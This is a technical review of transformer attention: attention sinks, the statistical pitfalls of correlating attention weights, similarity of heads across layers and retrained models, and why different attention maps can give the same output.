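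A network may put a lot of weight on a token that carries almost no information partly because softmax weights have to sum to one, even when no token is relevant to the query. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this constraint makes a sink unavoidable for one simple task. Each sequence in the task starts with a marker that has no content and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker, and at every other position it must output zero. As a single attention layer's error on this task approaches zero, its weight on the marker must approach one at every position except the trigger.

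The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that ordinary tokens keep a fixed share of the weight at positions where the output must be zero. Their value vectors then have to be close to zero. But the network must output the average of those vectors at the trigger, which it can't do if they are close to zero. The result is weaker for networks with several layers, where at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that attention can solve the task with no weight on the marker if the softmax is replaced with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one.

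The theorem covers an artificial task, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B, a Google language model, that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. The marker's value vector is the shortest in their example, so a large weight on it adds little to the output.

Barbero and colleagues see a broader benefit in sinks, which is that weight on a sink slows the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer mixes some, and too much mixing over many layers makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. When they replaced one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had also removed the opening marker. Their account implies that models trained on longer texts should have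 stronger sinks, and they confirmed this by training small models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences had many.

The two accounts are compatible, since both treat the sink as a way for a head to add almost nothing. If that is right, a head that can do this another way should not need a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by multiplying each head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1. The average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better. So sinks are not essential to a good language model, and it is risky to compare correlations from a gated model with those from an ungated one. In a long text, two heads that each put 46.7% of their weight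 on a shared sink and the rest on a single token, different for each head, have a correlation of about 0.43. With 4.8% on the sink, the correlation is practically zero, although the heads' agreement about the other tokens has not changed.

Sinks also vary by layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps around layer 2, the same layer where the first token's vector becomes much longer. A low correlation between a head in the first layer and one in the twentieth may therefore reflect only that the sink is present in the later layer and not the earlier one.

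Dropping the first token doesn't always solve the problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters had sinks at the first three tokens of a text, and others at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 that emerged only in the middle layers. BERT's sinks include the markers that separate sentences. Adding up the attention each token receives from all queries is a safer way to find sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes a rule that flags a token if this total exceeds the mean by a large factor, for example 1,000. That factor is too high for most texts. Every row sums to one, so the mean total is 1 and the largest possible total is the number of queries, which means that with that factor the rule can't flag any token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

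Statisticians have met the same problem in other data that sum to a constant. *Plant ionome diagnosis using sound balances*, which deals with nutrient concentrations in plants, uses the term "subcompositional incoherence" for test results that change depending on which components the total includes. No choice of components is correct for every purpose, so a researcher should report the correlation with and without the sinks, along with each head's weight on them.

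Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from three models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing a head with a large weight on the opening marker hardly changed the score. If two such heads have a correlation of 0.95 on a text, both probably contribute little on that text. This is a real similarity, but it is weak evidence that the heads respond to the same things.

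### Rank correlations and tiny weights

Rank coefficients limit the effect of a sink, because it counts as only one token among many. But they give all the other tokens equal influence too, including those with almost no weight. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues objected to Jain and Wallace's use of Kendall's tau for this reason in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), arguing that the order of the lowest-weighted tokens adds a lot of noise.

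If two heads both put 0.9 of their weight on the same token out of 100 and spread the remaining 0.1 almost evenly, in unrelated orders, their Pearson correlation is above 0.99. But tau is only about 0.02 on average, because of the 4,950 pairs of tokens, only the 99 that include the top token are certain to be in the same order in both heads. Tau can also be close to 1 when two heads focus on different words. For example, one head might put 0.9 on "film" and rank "dragged" second with 0.0015, while the other does the reverse and each of the other 98 tokens has the same weight in both heads. Only one pair is then in a different order, so tau is 0.9996, although the JSD is 0.61.

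The tail of small attention weights isn't always noise. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) compared each BERT head's attention with a gradient-based measure of how much the head's output depends on each token's vector. They found a Spearman correlation above 0.95 in three quarters of the heads. But the texts were short, and the two quantities are closely related by construction. Mohankumar and colleagues' objection is stronger for texts with thousands of tokens, most of which get negligible attention.

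If we try to fix this by computing the correlation only over important tokens, selecting them by attention weight creates a new bias. When we keep every token in either head's top k, a token that only one head favours has a high weight in one list and usually a low weight in the other. For A and B with k = 1, this leaves the pairs (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7), whose correlation is −1. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) contains a similar pattern, though it concerns heads' parameters, not their attention. Two scores for the similarity of heads in GPT-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.885 over all pairs of heads, but −0.251 over pairs in the top 3% by either score. Part of the drop occurs because the many unremarkable pairs drove the first figure, and part probably comes from the selection. A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing tokens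 without using the attention weights, for instance by keeping all nouns and verbs.

Mohankumar and colleagues reported Pearson correlation and JSD instead, but even these two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. They compared attention with gradients in a standard recurrent classifier and in one they trained to keep its hidden states distinct. On a dataset of tweets, the second classifier had a higher mean Pearson correlation (0.80 against 0.65), which suggests better agreement, but also a higher JSD (0.12 against 0.08), which suggests worse agreement.

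### Correlation across texts

All the correlations so far are across the tokens of one text. A researcher could instead correlate the weights on two tokens across many texts, for example to test whether reviews with a high weight on "film" tend to have a low weight on "dragged". The fixed sum is a much bigger problem for this calculation.

If the weight on one token rises, the others must fall by the same total amount. A token's covariances with all the other tokens therefore add up to minus its own variance, and at least one of them has to be negative. If n tokens are interchangeable, every pair has a correlation of

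r = −1 / (n − 1),

which is −1 for two tokens, −0.25 for five and −0.01 for 100. These values say nothing about what the network has learned.

*Proportionality*, a paper on molecular biology data, credits Karl Pearson with observing that independent quantities become correlated when we divide them by a common quantity, which he called spurious correlation. Softmax divides each exp(sᵢ) by the total, so tokens with unrelated scores can have related weights. According to *NetCoMi*, which describes software for analysing microbes, the bias gets stronger as diversity falls. By analogy, the bias is stronger for a head that puts most of its weight on a few tokens than for a diffuse one.

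The bias can also be positive. Schwager, Mallick and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Bayesian method for detecting pairwise associations in compositional data* that spurious correlation can take any value from −1 to 1, depending on the means and variances of the quantities before they are divided by their total. If two quantities dominate both the total and its variation, the correlation between their shares is pushed towards −1. It is pushed towards 1 when both quantities are large but steady and the others fluctuate, because the two shares then shrink and grow together.

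An attention sink can produce the second pattern. If the exponentiated scores of "film" and "dragged" both stay near 4, while the sink's is 2 in one review and 24 in another, the weights on both words fall from 0.4 to 0.125. Across many reviews, the two weights would be strongly correlated even though the words' scores are unrelated.

There are two ways to account for the correlation that the softmax creates by dividing by a shared sum. One is to compare ratios of attention weights, because ln(αᵢ/αⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ, which doesn't depend on the other scores. The other is to shuffle each token's scores across texts, apply the softmax again and measure the correlation that remains. That correlation comes from the division alone, so it is a better baseline than zero.

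The constraint has no such effect on correlations over the tokens of one text. If we shuffle one head's weights among the tokens at random, the average Pearson correlation with any other head is exactly zero.

### Words and sentences

In a hierarchical network, the sentence weights sum to one over the document and the word weights sum to one within each sentence. In documents of two sentences, the two sentence weights therefore have a correlation of −1 across documents in any network whose sentence weights vary at all. This correlation is not evidence that the network has learned to trade one sentence off against the other.

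Multiplying each word's weight by its sentence's weight makes words comparable across sentences, but the product mixes variation in the two weights. If only the sentence weights vary between documents, words in the same sentence have a correlation of 1, because they share a factor. If only the word weights vary, and each sentence has two words, the correlation within a sentence is −1. In practice, correlations fall between these extremes, and their sign depends largely on whether the sentence weights or the word weights vary more.

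Comparing the two levels with each other is even less informative. The correlation between each word's raw weight and the weight of its sentence, computed over all the words in a document, is close to zero for almost any network, so a value near zero does not show that the levels capture different information. Within a sentence of m words, the word weights average 1/m regardless of which words the network favours. If all the sentences are equally long, the average word weight is the same in sentences with high and low weights, and the correlation is exactly zero.

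When sentences differ in length, the sign of the correlation depends on their lengths. Suppose two sentences have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with word weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first and 0.9 and 0.1 in the second. The correlation is −0.29, and it is negative only because the more heavily weighted sentence is longer. Rearranging the word weights within each sentence doesn't change the correlation, and making them more or less even can change its size but never its sign. A researcher would learn more by testing whether removing words from heavily weighted sentences affects the prediction more than removing other words, which requires information from outside the attention weights.

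### Checks for a reported correlation

If a paper reports a mean correlation of 0.05 between two heads, the first thing to check is how it treated sinks, including whether the text began with the opening marker. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place, and about 91% of its heads had a sink by their looser threshold of 0.3. When they left the marker out, the share fell to 0.05% and the model's predictions became far worse, so attention maps from such a run describe a malfunctioning model.

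A shuffled baseline shows how much correlation to expect by chance. Its average is zero, but typical values are slightly negative when heads are focused. If two heads each attend to one token out of 100, about 99 shuffles in 100 give a correlation of −0.01, and the rest give 1. A stricter baseline pairs one head's map on a text with the other head's map on a different text of the same length. This preserves attention sinks and positional patterns but breaks the link to the words. If the correlation is no higher for matching texts than for mismatched ones, there is no evidence that the heads' agreement depends on the text's content.

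Retrained copies of a network provide another baseline. If copies that differ only in their random starting point have a correlation of 0.45, then a correlation of 0.40 between two different designs is weak evidence that the designs make networks attend to different inputs. Researchers can follow the example of Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight retrained classifiers, but in networks with many heads they must first match the heads between copies.

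Entropy is needed because Pearson correlation doesn't measure how diffuse a head's attention is. A mixture of 1% A and 99% uniform distribution has a correlation of exactly 1 with A, even though the JSD between them is 0.136. Correlation can therefore fail to show the main difference that *ProxyAttn* found between heads.

Text length changes the correlation even when the heads' behaviour stays the same. Two heads that each attend to a single, different token have a correlation of −0.11 with ten tokens available and −0.001 with 1,000, so an average over short and long texts, or over early and late queries in one text, mixes values on different scales. Brunner and colleagues also showed that when a text has more tokens than the size of a head's output, which is 64 in BERT, different attention distributions can produce exactly the same output. Pascual and colleagues therefore limited their texts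 to 64 tokens. In longer texts, some differences that lower the correlation may not affect the rest of the network.

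## How similar attention is across heads, layers and retrained models

In trained language models, heads in the same layer mostly put their weight on the same tokens, and so do neighbouring layers. Their weights differ much more on the tokens that get little weight. Retraining a network from a different random starting point gives nearly identical heads in the first layer but noticeably different ones in the middle layers. Some of this similarity has little to do with the text, because attention sinks and the causal mask can make different heads look alike.

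### Heads within one model

In 2019, Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens and computed the JSD between every pair of its 144 heads, or 10,296 pairs. They plotted the heads as points on a plane so that the distances between points matched the divergences as closely as possible. Heads from the same layer tended to lie close together. This surprised the researchers, because Tu and colleagues had improved machine translation in 2018 by encouraging heads to behave differently. Clark's team speculated that the cause might be attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero at random during training.

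Heads may also be similar because they attend to the same markers. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention goes to the markers that separate the parts of a text. If two heads each put half their weight on the same token, their JSD can't exceed 0.347, half the maximum, however they spread the rest.

A later experiment suggests that attention to markers only partly explains why heads are similar. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma and Fard (2022) trained a BERT-base model from scratch on Java code. Its heads gave the opening and separating markers at most about 10% of their attention on average, compared with up to 60% in the English model. Yet the divergences between heads were slightly smaller than in English, possibly because code is so repetitive. The middle layers were more diverse than the lower and higher ones.

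*ProxyAttn* studied longer texts and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. For pairs of heads in the same layer, it measured how much of one head's weight fell on the 1,024 tokens that the other attended to most. The text had about 8,000 tokens, so a head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.13. Scores were very high outside the first layer. The overlap remained substantial after the researchers removed the attention sinks and rescaled the remaining weights, so the sinks alone don't explain it.

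The researchers also ranked all the tokens by their average weight across heads. When they added up one head's weights in this shared order, the total grew almost as fast as it did in the head's own ranking. The heads differed mainly in how soon the total levelled off. Some heads put nearly all their weight on a few tokens, while others still gave considerable weight to tokens much further down.

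The researchers also built a method on this finding, which tests it more practically. The method averages the queries and keys of Llama's 32 heads into a single "proxy" head, which ranks blocks of text by importance. Each real head then attends to only the top blocks, and how many depends on how concentrated its attention is. The model skipped 69% of the attention computation and averaged 90.2 on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, compared with 89.5 with full attention. Giving every head the same number of blocks worked considerably worse.

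The result holds less well in other models. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxy heads, and in Llama 3.1 70B, using one proxy head for 64 heads lowered the RULER score from 65.0 to 62.2. The method also keeps whole blocks of text, so the test can't detect whether two heads rely on different words in the same block. Heads seem to share enough of their top tokens for a few heads to choose which parts of a long text to read, but this doesn't show that the heads do the same thing with those parts.

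### Neighbouring layers

Several groups have compared attention across layers to find ways to save computation. If layer 17 attends to the same tokens as layer 16, it can reuse layer 16's selection instead of searching the whole text again.

Deshmukh and colleagues measured how similar attention is across layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using a question-answering dataset with an average text length of 2,300 tokens. They took the 256 tokens that one layer attended to most and calculated how much attention a later layer gave them, as a share of the attention it gave its own top 256. This share was above 98% for most pairs of nearby layers. For example, layer 16's top tokens scored 99% in layers 17 and 18. The share generally fell as the layers got further apart.

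*LongCat Sparse Attention* compared layers of LongCat-Flash-Lite, a 69-billion-parameter model, on 20 texts of 8,192 tokens. Adjacent layers shared only 57.4% of their top tokens, but one layer's top tokens received 93.2% of the next layer's attention.

The 57% and 98% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the models are very different. The 57% is a top-k overlap, while the 98% is recovered weight, most of which falls on a small number of tokens. The 98% is also a share of the achievable maximum rather than of all the attention. In almost all of Llama's layers and heads, the top 256 tokens hold about 95% of the weight, so 98% of the achievable maximum is at most about 93% of the total, which is practically the same as the LongCat figure for captured attention.

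The LongCat model also shows how two layers can select many different tokens and still put most of their weight on the same ones. On average, 83% of its attention goes to the start of the text and to the tokens just before the query, which the design defines as the first 16 tokens and the most recent 1,024. Suppose that each layer selects 2,048 tokens, the design's usual number, and always includes these 1,040. An overlap of 57.4% is about 1,176 tokens, so the two layers would share only about 136 of their other 1,008 choices. But the differences would all be among tokens that receive the remaining 17% of the weight. This split is only illustrative, because in practice layers need not select every recent token.

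The researchers used the last 2,048 queries in each text. For these queries, two random selections of 2,048 tokens would overlap by 25% to 33%. An overlap of 57% is clearly more than chance, but it is less impressive than it would be in a much longer text.

*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares token selection across the 47 layers of a 30-billion-parameter model. A small selector in each layer picks the 2,048 tokens that the layer's heads may attend to. Over 768 texts of 200,000 tokens each, adjacent layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. Chance overlap is about 1% for a query near the end of such a text. The layers formed blocks, such as layers 17 to 30, with high overlap inside each block and sharper drops at the boundaries. Early and late layers shared 40% or less.

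*HyLRA* found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 with 60,000 tokens. Consecutive layers shared many of their top 2,048 tokens, especially deeper in the network.

| Study | Model and text length | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 2,300 tokens on average | Share of achievable attention that another layer's top 256 tokens recover | Above 98% for most nearby layers |
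| *LongCat Sparse Attention* | LongCat-Flash-Lite, 8,192 tokens | Top-k overlap | 57.4% for adjacent layers |
| *LongCat Sparse Attention* | LongCat-Flash-Lite, 8,192 tokens | Share of all attention that another layer's top tokens recover | 93.2% for adjacent layers |
| Bai and colleagues | 30B model with selectors, 200,000 tokens | Overlap of the selectors' top 2,048 tokens | 70–100% for adjacent layers, 40% or less between early and late layers |
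| *HyLRA* | DeepSeek-R1, 60,000 tokens | Overlap of the top 2,048 tokens | Substantial for consecutive layers |

The first layer can be an exception. In Llama 3.1 8B, its attention is much more diffuse than that of later layers, so no small selection of tokens can represent it well. *HyLRA* reports a related difference in Qwen3-32B. Restricting the first layer to its own top 2,048 tokens produced a relative error of 0.25 in the next layer's input, compared with 0.016 for the same restriction in layer 7.

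High similarity does not make layers interchangeable. Deshmukh and colleagues could reuse the choice of tokens, but accuracy fell when they reused the attention weights. The LongCat researchers found that simply reusing another layer's selection made their model much worse, despite the 93.2% similarity. They had to train each selector to serve two layers, and sharing among four layers still reduced accuracy on long texts.

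Bai and colleagues wanted to remove half of the selectors and compared ways of choosing which ones. They first chose the layers where using another layer's selection changed the attention output least, as measured by cosine similarity. The model's average score on three long-text benchmarks fell from 54.0 to 49.8, slightly below the 50.7 they got by removing selectors at regular intervals. When they instead chose layers by how much each removal hurt the model's predictions, the average returned to 54.0. They argue that an overlap score counts how many tokens two layers share but ignores which ones differ. A few missing tokens can matter a great deal, and errors in an early layer pass through all the layers above it.

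### Why some studies find similarity and others find specialisation

Clark and colleagues also found highly specialised heads in BERT, even though its heads clustered by layer. One head linked nouns to their determiners with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a baseline that always chose the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the baseline.

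Both findings can be true because a specialised head's function often doesn't apply to the current token. The direct-object head, for example, mostly attends to a separator when the query token is not a noun. Suppose two heads process a 20-token text, and each performs its special function for a different token. For the other 18 tokens, both heads put all their weight on the same separator. Even if their attention has no overlap for the remaining two tokens, their average JSD is only 0.07, a tenth of the maximum. The heads would therefore look nearly identical in a study that averages over all tokens, but completely different in one that examines only their special cases.

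Efficiency studies tend to find similarity because they test whether a set of hundreds or thousands of tokens contains nearly everything that a head or layer needs. A set that large can include many tokens that only some heads use. Interpretability studies, by contrast, often look for the single token a head attends to most. The grammar tests also excluded BERT's special markers, which receive much of the attention that heads have in common.

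Studies also differ in how they treat individual heads. Deshmukh and colleagues compute their layer scores from attention averaged over heads, and the selectors in the 30B model learn from a similar average. These averages can't show whether heads specialise. Interpretability studies usually look for the best examples instead. The BERT head that did best across all grammatical relations reached only 34.5%, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word, so a list of the best head for each relation makes heads look more specialised than a typical one is.

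Researchers who claim that heads attend to the same things should therefore report how many tokens the comparison allowed, and those who claim that heads specialise should report how often the specialised behaviour appears.

### Training the same network again

Separate models from the same family can also have similar attention. In *IAM*, Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025) replaced attention maps in the upper half of Qwen2-72B with the most similar maps, by cosine similarity, from a smaller Qwen2 model. The large model's log perplexity, which is higher when it predicts text less well, rose from 2.136 to 2.414 with maps from the 7B model and to 2.577 with maps from the 0.5B model. Its predictions got worse, but it still worked with attention maps from models no more than a tenth of its size.

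Choosing the replacements by Pearson correlation instead raised log perplexity to 5.376 and 4.976. The formulas give little reason to expect such a gap, because Pearson correlation subtracts a mean weight of only about 0.02 for the unmasked part of a 100-token map. The result is weak evidence against Pearson correlation in general, but it shows that the choice of measure can change which heads count as a match.

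Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether two teams that train the same network on the same data would end up with the same heads. They trained 26 versions of small GPT-style models. Twenty-four cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, two training algorithms, and the presence or absence of the feedforward parts that normally follow attention. The other two are GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained with each algorithm. The paper counts these as 26 architectures, although only 13 differ in design. They trained each GPT-2 version five times and every other version 50 times, with a new random seed each time, for a total of 1,210 models.

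They then ran 100 prompts of 15 to 80 tokens through the models and flattened each attention map into a list. For each head in one copy, they computed the cosine similarity with every head in the same layer of another copy, averaged it over the prompts and kept the best match. A head's stability is the average of its best matches over all the other copies:

stability(h) = mean over copies [ max over heads j ( mean over prompts cos(Aₕ, Aⱼ) ) ]

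Here Aₕ is the flattened map of head h, and Aⱼ is the map of head j in the other copy for the same prompt. Taking the best match accounts for heads having no fixed order. But two heads in one copy can match the same head in another, so high scores do not guarantee that heads correspond one to one.

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was always near the middle. When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer of the other copy, scores rose only slightly. Most of the best matches still came from a similar depth, though heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

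Middle-layer heads were also the most distinct, with the lowest average similarity to the other heads in their layer. This agrees with what Sharma and Fard found in their Java model. The method partly links this distinctness to the middle layers' lower match scores across copies. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same map, each will have a good match in every copy, so the perfect score in layer 1 may mean only that its heads are alike. However, eight very different heads could also reappear in every copy, so diversity alone does not explain the middle layers' lower scores.

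The training algorithm made a large difference to stability. Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a common method for adjusting a network's weights, with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). They tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all ten versions with 8 or 12 layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.84, and each value came from only 8 or 12 layers. AdamW clearly increased stability in the deeper models and in all the models without feedforward parts, while prediction quality hardly changed. Models that predict text about equally well can therefore differ in how reproducible their heads are.

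The residual stream, the running sum to which every head adds its output, was more stable than the heads. This could explain why retrained copies behave alike even though their heads differ. But the researchers measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether the same inputs are close together in both models and ignores rotations of the vectors. A CKA score of 0.9 does not mean the same as a cosine similarity of 0.9 between attention maps, so the comparison supports the idea that the stream is more stable, but not any particular estimate of how much more.

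The researchers removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, as we might expect with 8 to 16 heads per layer, so the result is tentative.

### How sinks and the first row raise the score

A cosine similarity of 0.70 can overstate how much two heads agree, because some of it can come from the form of a causal attention map. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of every map is a single weight of 1, and any two heads match perfectly there. If both heads also put a lot of weight on the first token in later rows, this shared attention sink raises their similarity further.

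The following values are calculated for made-up heads.

| Two heads | Cosine, 5 tokens | Cosine, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on one token per row, never the same token after the first row | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Weight spread evenly over separate halves of the available tokens after the first row | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 on the first token and 0.4 on one other token, a different one for each head where possible | 0.84 | 0.71 |

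The last pair scores 0.71 in a 50-token text, about the same as the least stable layer in the 8-layer model, although the two heads' attention matches almost nowhere except at the sink. The real heads may not have behaved this way. But Bali and colleagues compared complete maps, and their configuration by default puts an opening marker, where sinks usually form, before each prompt. The real heads' similarity on ordinary words could therefore be well below 0.70.

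All three scores in the table fall as the text gets longer, even though the heads follow the same rule throughout. Bali and colleagues likewise found that stability dropped sharply with length when they cut the same 20 prompts to between 5 and 50 words. They attribute the drop to more varied interactions between tokens. That may be right, but some decline would appear anyway, because the forced first row is a fifth of a five-token map and only a fiftieth of a 50-token one.

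Diffuse attention raises the similarity score too. Two heads that spread their weight evenly over all tokens have a cosine similarity of 1 on any text. This complicates the result on weight decay, because smaller query weights tend to produce smaller attention scores, which flatten the softmax. AdamW might therefore increase stability partly by making heads more diffuse, without making them respond to the same words. Reporting each layer's attention entropy under both algorithms would show whether this happened.

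To remove the forced agreement, a researcher has to drop the first token, rescale the rows, and also drop the first two rows, because without the first token the second row has only one token left and must put all its attention there. Comparing each head with its best match on a different prompt of the same length would also help. If stability in layer 5 were still 0.65 with mismatched prompts, most of the 0.70 would come from sinks, position and the mask.

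### What this means for naming a head's role

Researchers often label heads by what they do, but heads reproduce poorly across retrained models, so a label may apply only to the copy studied. If a head in one trained copy of GPT-2 links pronouns to names, researchers need evidence from other copies before concluding that GPT-2's design leads to such a head, especially if the head is in the middle layers.

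Low stability does not refute such a claim either. The score averages over every row of the map, while a named role may involve only a few rows. Two copies could each have a head that links direct objects to verbs and still get a low score because the heads behave differently when there is no direct object. Training might also split one role between two heads, neither of which would match the original well. A better test is to repeat the original experiment on each copy and count how many copies have a head that passes.

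The name given to a head also depends on which alternative explanations the researcher has ruled out. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, a very small language model, one head put an average weight of 0.76 on the word that settled the meaning, 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. But in every sentence that word came directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would also have scored well.

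To test the heads they had identified in Pythia-14M as helping to settle the meaning of ambiguous words, Rivière and Trott put extra words between the ambiguous word and its cue, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and wrote sentences in which the cue was a different part of speech. The heads were only partly robust to these changes, while several heads in the larger Pythia-410M held up well. Removing the heads made both models worse at telling the meanings apart, particularly the smaller one. So the heads contributed to the task, but "disambiguation head" is too general a name for what the smaller model had learned. Rivière and Trott also studied how these heads develop during training, and repeated that analysis on all the available random seeds of the 14M model. Few studies of named heads include this check.

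A safety monitor built around a particular head may therefore stop working when the model is retrained. Its developers would have to find the head again in each new model and check that it still has the same function. Larger models may behave differently. The largest that Bali and colleagues trained has only 124 million parameters, and they trained it just five times with each algorithm.

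## Why heads with different attention can do the same work

An attention map shows where a head takes information from, but not what information it takes or how much that information changes the layer's output. Two heads can contribute nearly the same thing with very different maps, or unrelated things with identical maps. So we can't determine how much the heads' work overlaps in a trained model from the distances between their attention maps alone.

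### Same output, different weights

Suppose a query can attend to only two tokens, with value vectors (1, 2) and (1.02, 1.98). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the output (1.002, 1.998), and swapping the weights gives (1.018, 1.982). The TVD between the two distributions is 0.8 and the JSD is 0.368, more than half its maximum. Yet the outputs differ by only about 1% of their length, because the value vectors are nearly equal.

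Suppose two heads both give two tokens attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but have different value matrices. Head 1 turns the tokens into the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its output is (0.9, 0.1). Head 2 turns the same tokens into (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so its output is (−0.1, 0.9). The JSD between their attention distributions is zero, but their outputs are at right angles. Each head's output then passes through its own part of the layer's output matrix, which can make the heads' contributions differ even more.

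### Weighting attention by vector length

One remedy is to measure how much each token adds to the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, combine the value and output matrices into one transformation, f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O, where x is a token's vector. A head's contribution to the layer is then

y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

and they score each token by the length of its term, αⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, instead of by αⱼ alone. A token with a large weight and a very short transformed vector gets a low score.

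In BERT-base, run on 992 Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues' data, the lengths of the transformed vectors within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean. The spread is modest, but for some tokens the lengths systematically offset the attention weights. The Spearman correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for other tokens. Separators and punctuation receive a lot of attention in BERT but contribute little once vector length is included. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add.

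Vector lengths also contain information that the weights lack. Words that were rarer in BERT's training data tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mostly by giving them shorter vectors, which a heat map of weights cannot show. Kobayashi and colleagues also recovered more accurate word alignments from the lengths than from the weights in a German-to-English translation model.

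Weighting by length corrects for tokens that add little, but it ignores direction. If two tokens have equal weights and transformed vectors of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), both get a high score even though they cancel out. The method also doesn't help when tokens are interchangeable, as with the near-identical value vectors above. Their lengths are 2.24 and 2.23, so the scores still split about nine to one, with the larger score on a different token for each set of weights.

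### How many distributions give the same output

In a long text, different attention weights can usually give a head the same output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call weights identifiable if we can work them out from the head's output, and they show by counting equations that we generally can't once the text has more tokens than a value vector has entries.

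Take a query that can attend to T tokens, with value vectors of d entries each. Stack the value vectors as the rows of a matrix V, and write the query's weights as a row a, so that the output is aV. Now add a change c to the weights. The output stays the same if

cV = 0,

which is d equations, one for each entry of the output. The weights still sum to one if the entries of c sum to zero, which is one more equation. There are T unknowns and d + 1 linear equations, so there are at least T − d − 1 independent solutions. For a text of 512 tokens and value vectors of 64 entries, that is 447. There are more if the value vectors span fewer than d dimensions. Since the rest of the network receives only the output, none of these changes affects the prediction.

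The smallest interesting case has three tokens and value vectors with a single entry, say 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 1. T − d − 1 is 1, so the only changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights are multiples of (1, −2, 1). Adding 0.3 times this vector gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), and subtracting 0.2 times it gives (0, 1, 0). Both new distributions give an output of 1, but they put their weight on entirely different tokens, so their JSD is ln 2, the maximum.

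The number of guaranteed independent changes depends on how many tokens the query can attend to. Under a causal mask, the hundredth token of a text can attend to only 100 tokens, which guarantees 35 independent changes if the value vectors have 64 entries. The first 65 tokens have no guaranteed changes. Longer value vectors also reduce the number. Llama 3.1 8B has value vectors of 128 entries, so 512 available tokens guarantee 383 changes, compared with 447 for vectors of 64 entries.

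The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any permitted direction is valid. The largest possible step in a direction c is the smallest value of aᵢ/|cᵢ| among the tokens whose weight falls. In a long text most tokens have negligible weight, and a typical change lowers many of them, so even the largest step may be tiny. A head with nearly all its weight on one token may be almost unable to change its weights, even with 447 directions available.

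A more serious limit is that the model's queries and keys may be unable to produce the alternatives. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a head computes its scores as products of queries and keys, so the rank of its score matrix can't exceed the number of entries in a key. To produce a given attention map, the scores must equal the logarithms of the weights, plus any constant for each row. They trained a classifier on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and for each one constructed 1,000 alternative attention maps that left the head's output unchanged. Every alternative required a score matrix with a rank above 64, the highest rank the head could produce.

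That experiment sampled alternatives at random, so it doesn't prove that none are reachable. But a simple count suggests that they are rarer than 447 dimensions of freedom would imply. If the keys stay fixed and only one query changes, there are 64 numbers to adjust and 64 conditions to meet to keep the output fixed, which in general leaves no continuous range of alternatives. Changing the keys as well restores some freedom, but every query in the head uses the same keys, so the other rows of the map would change too.

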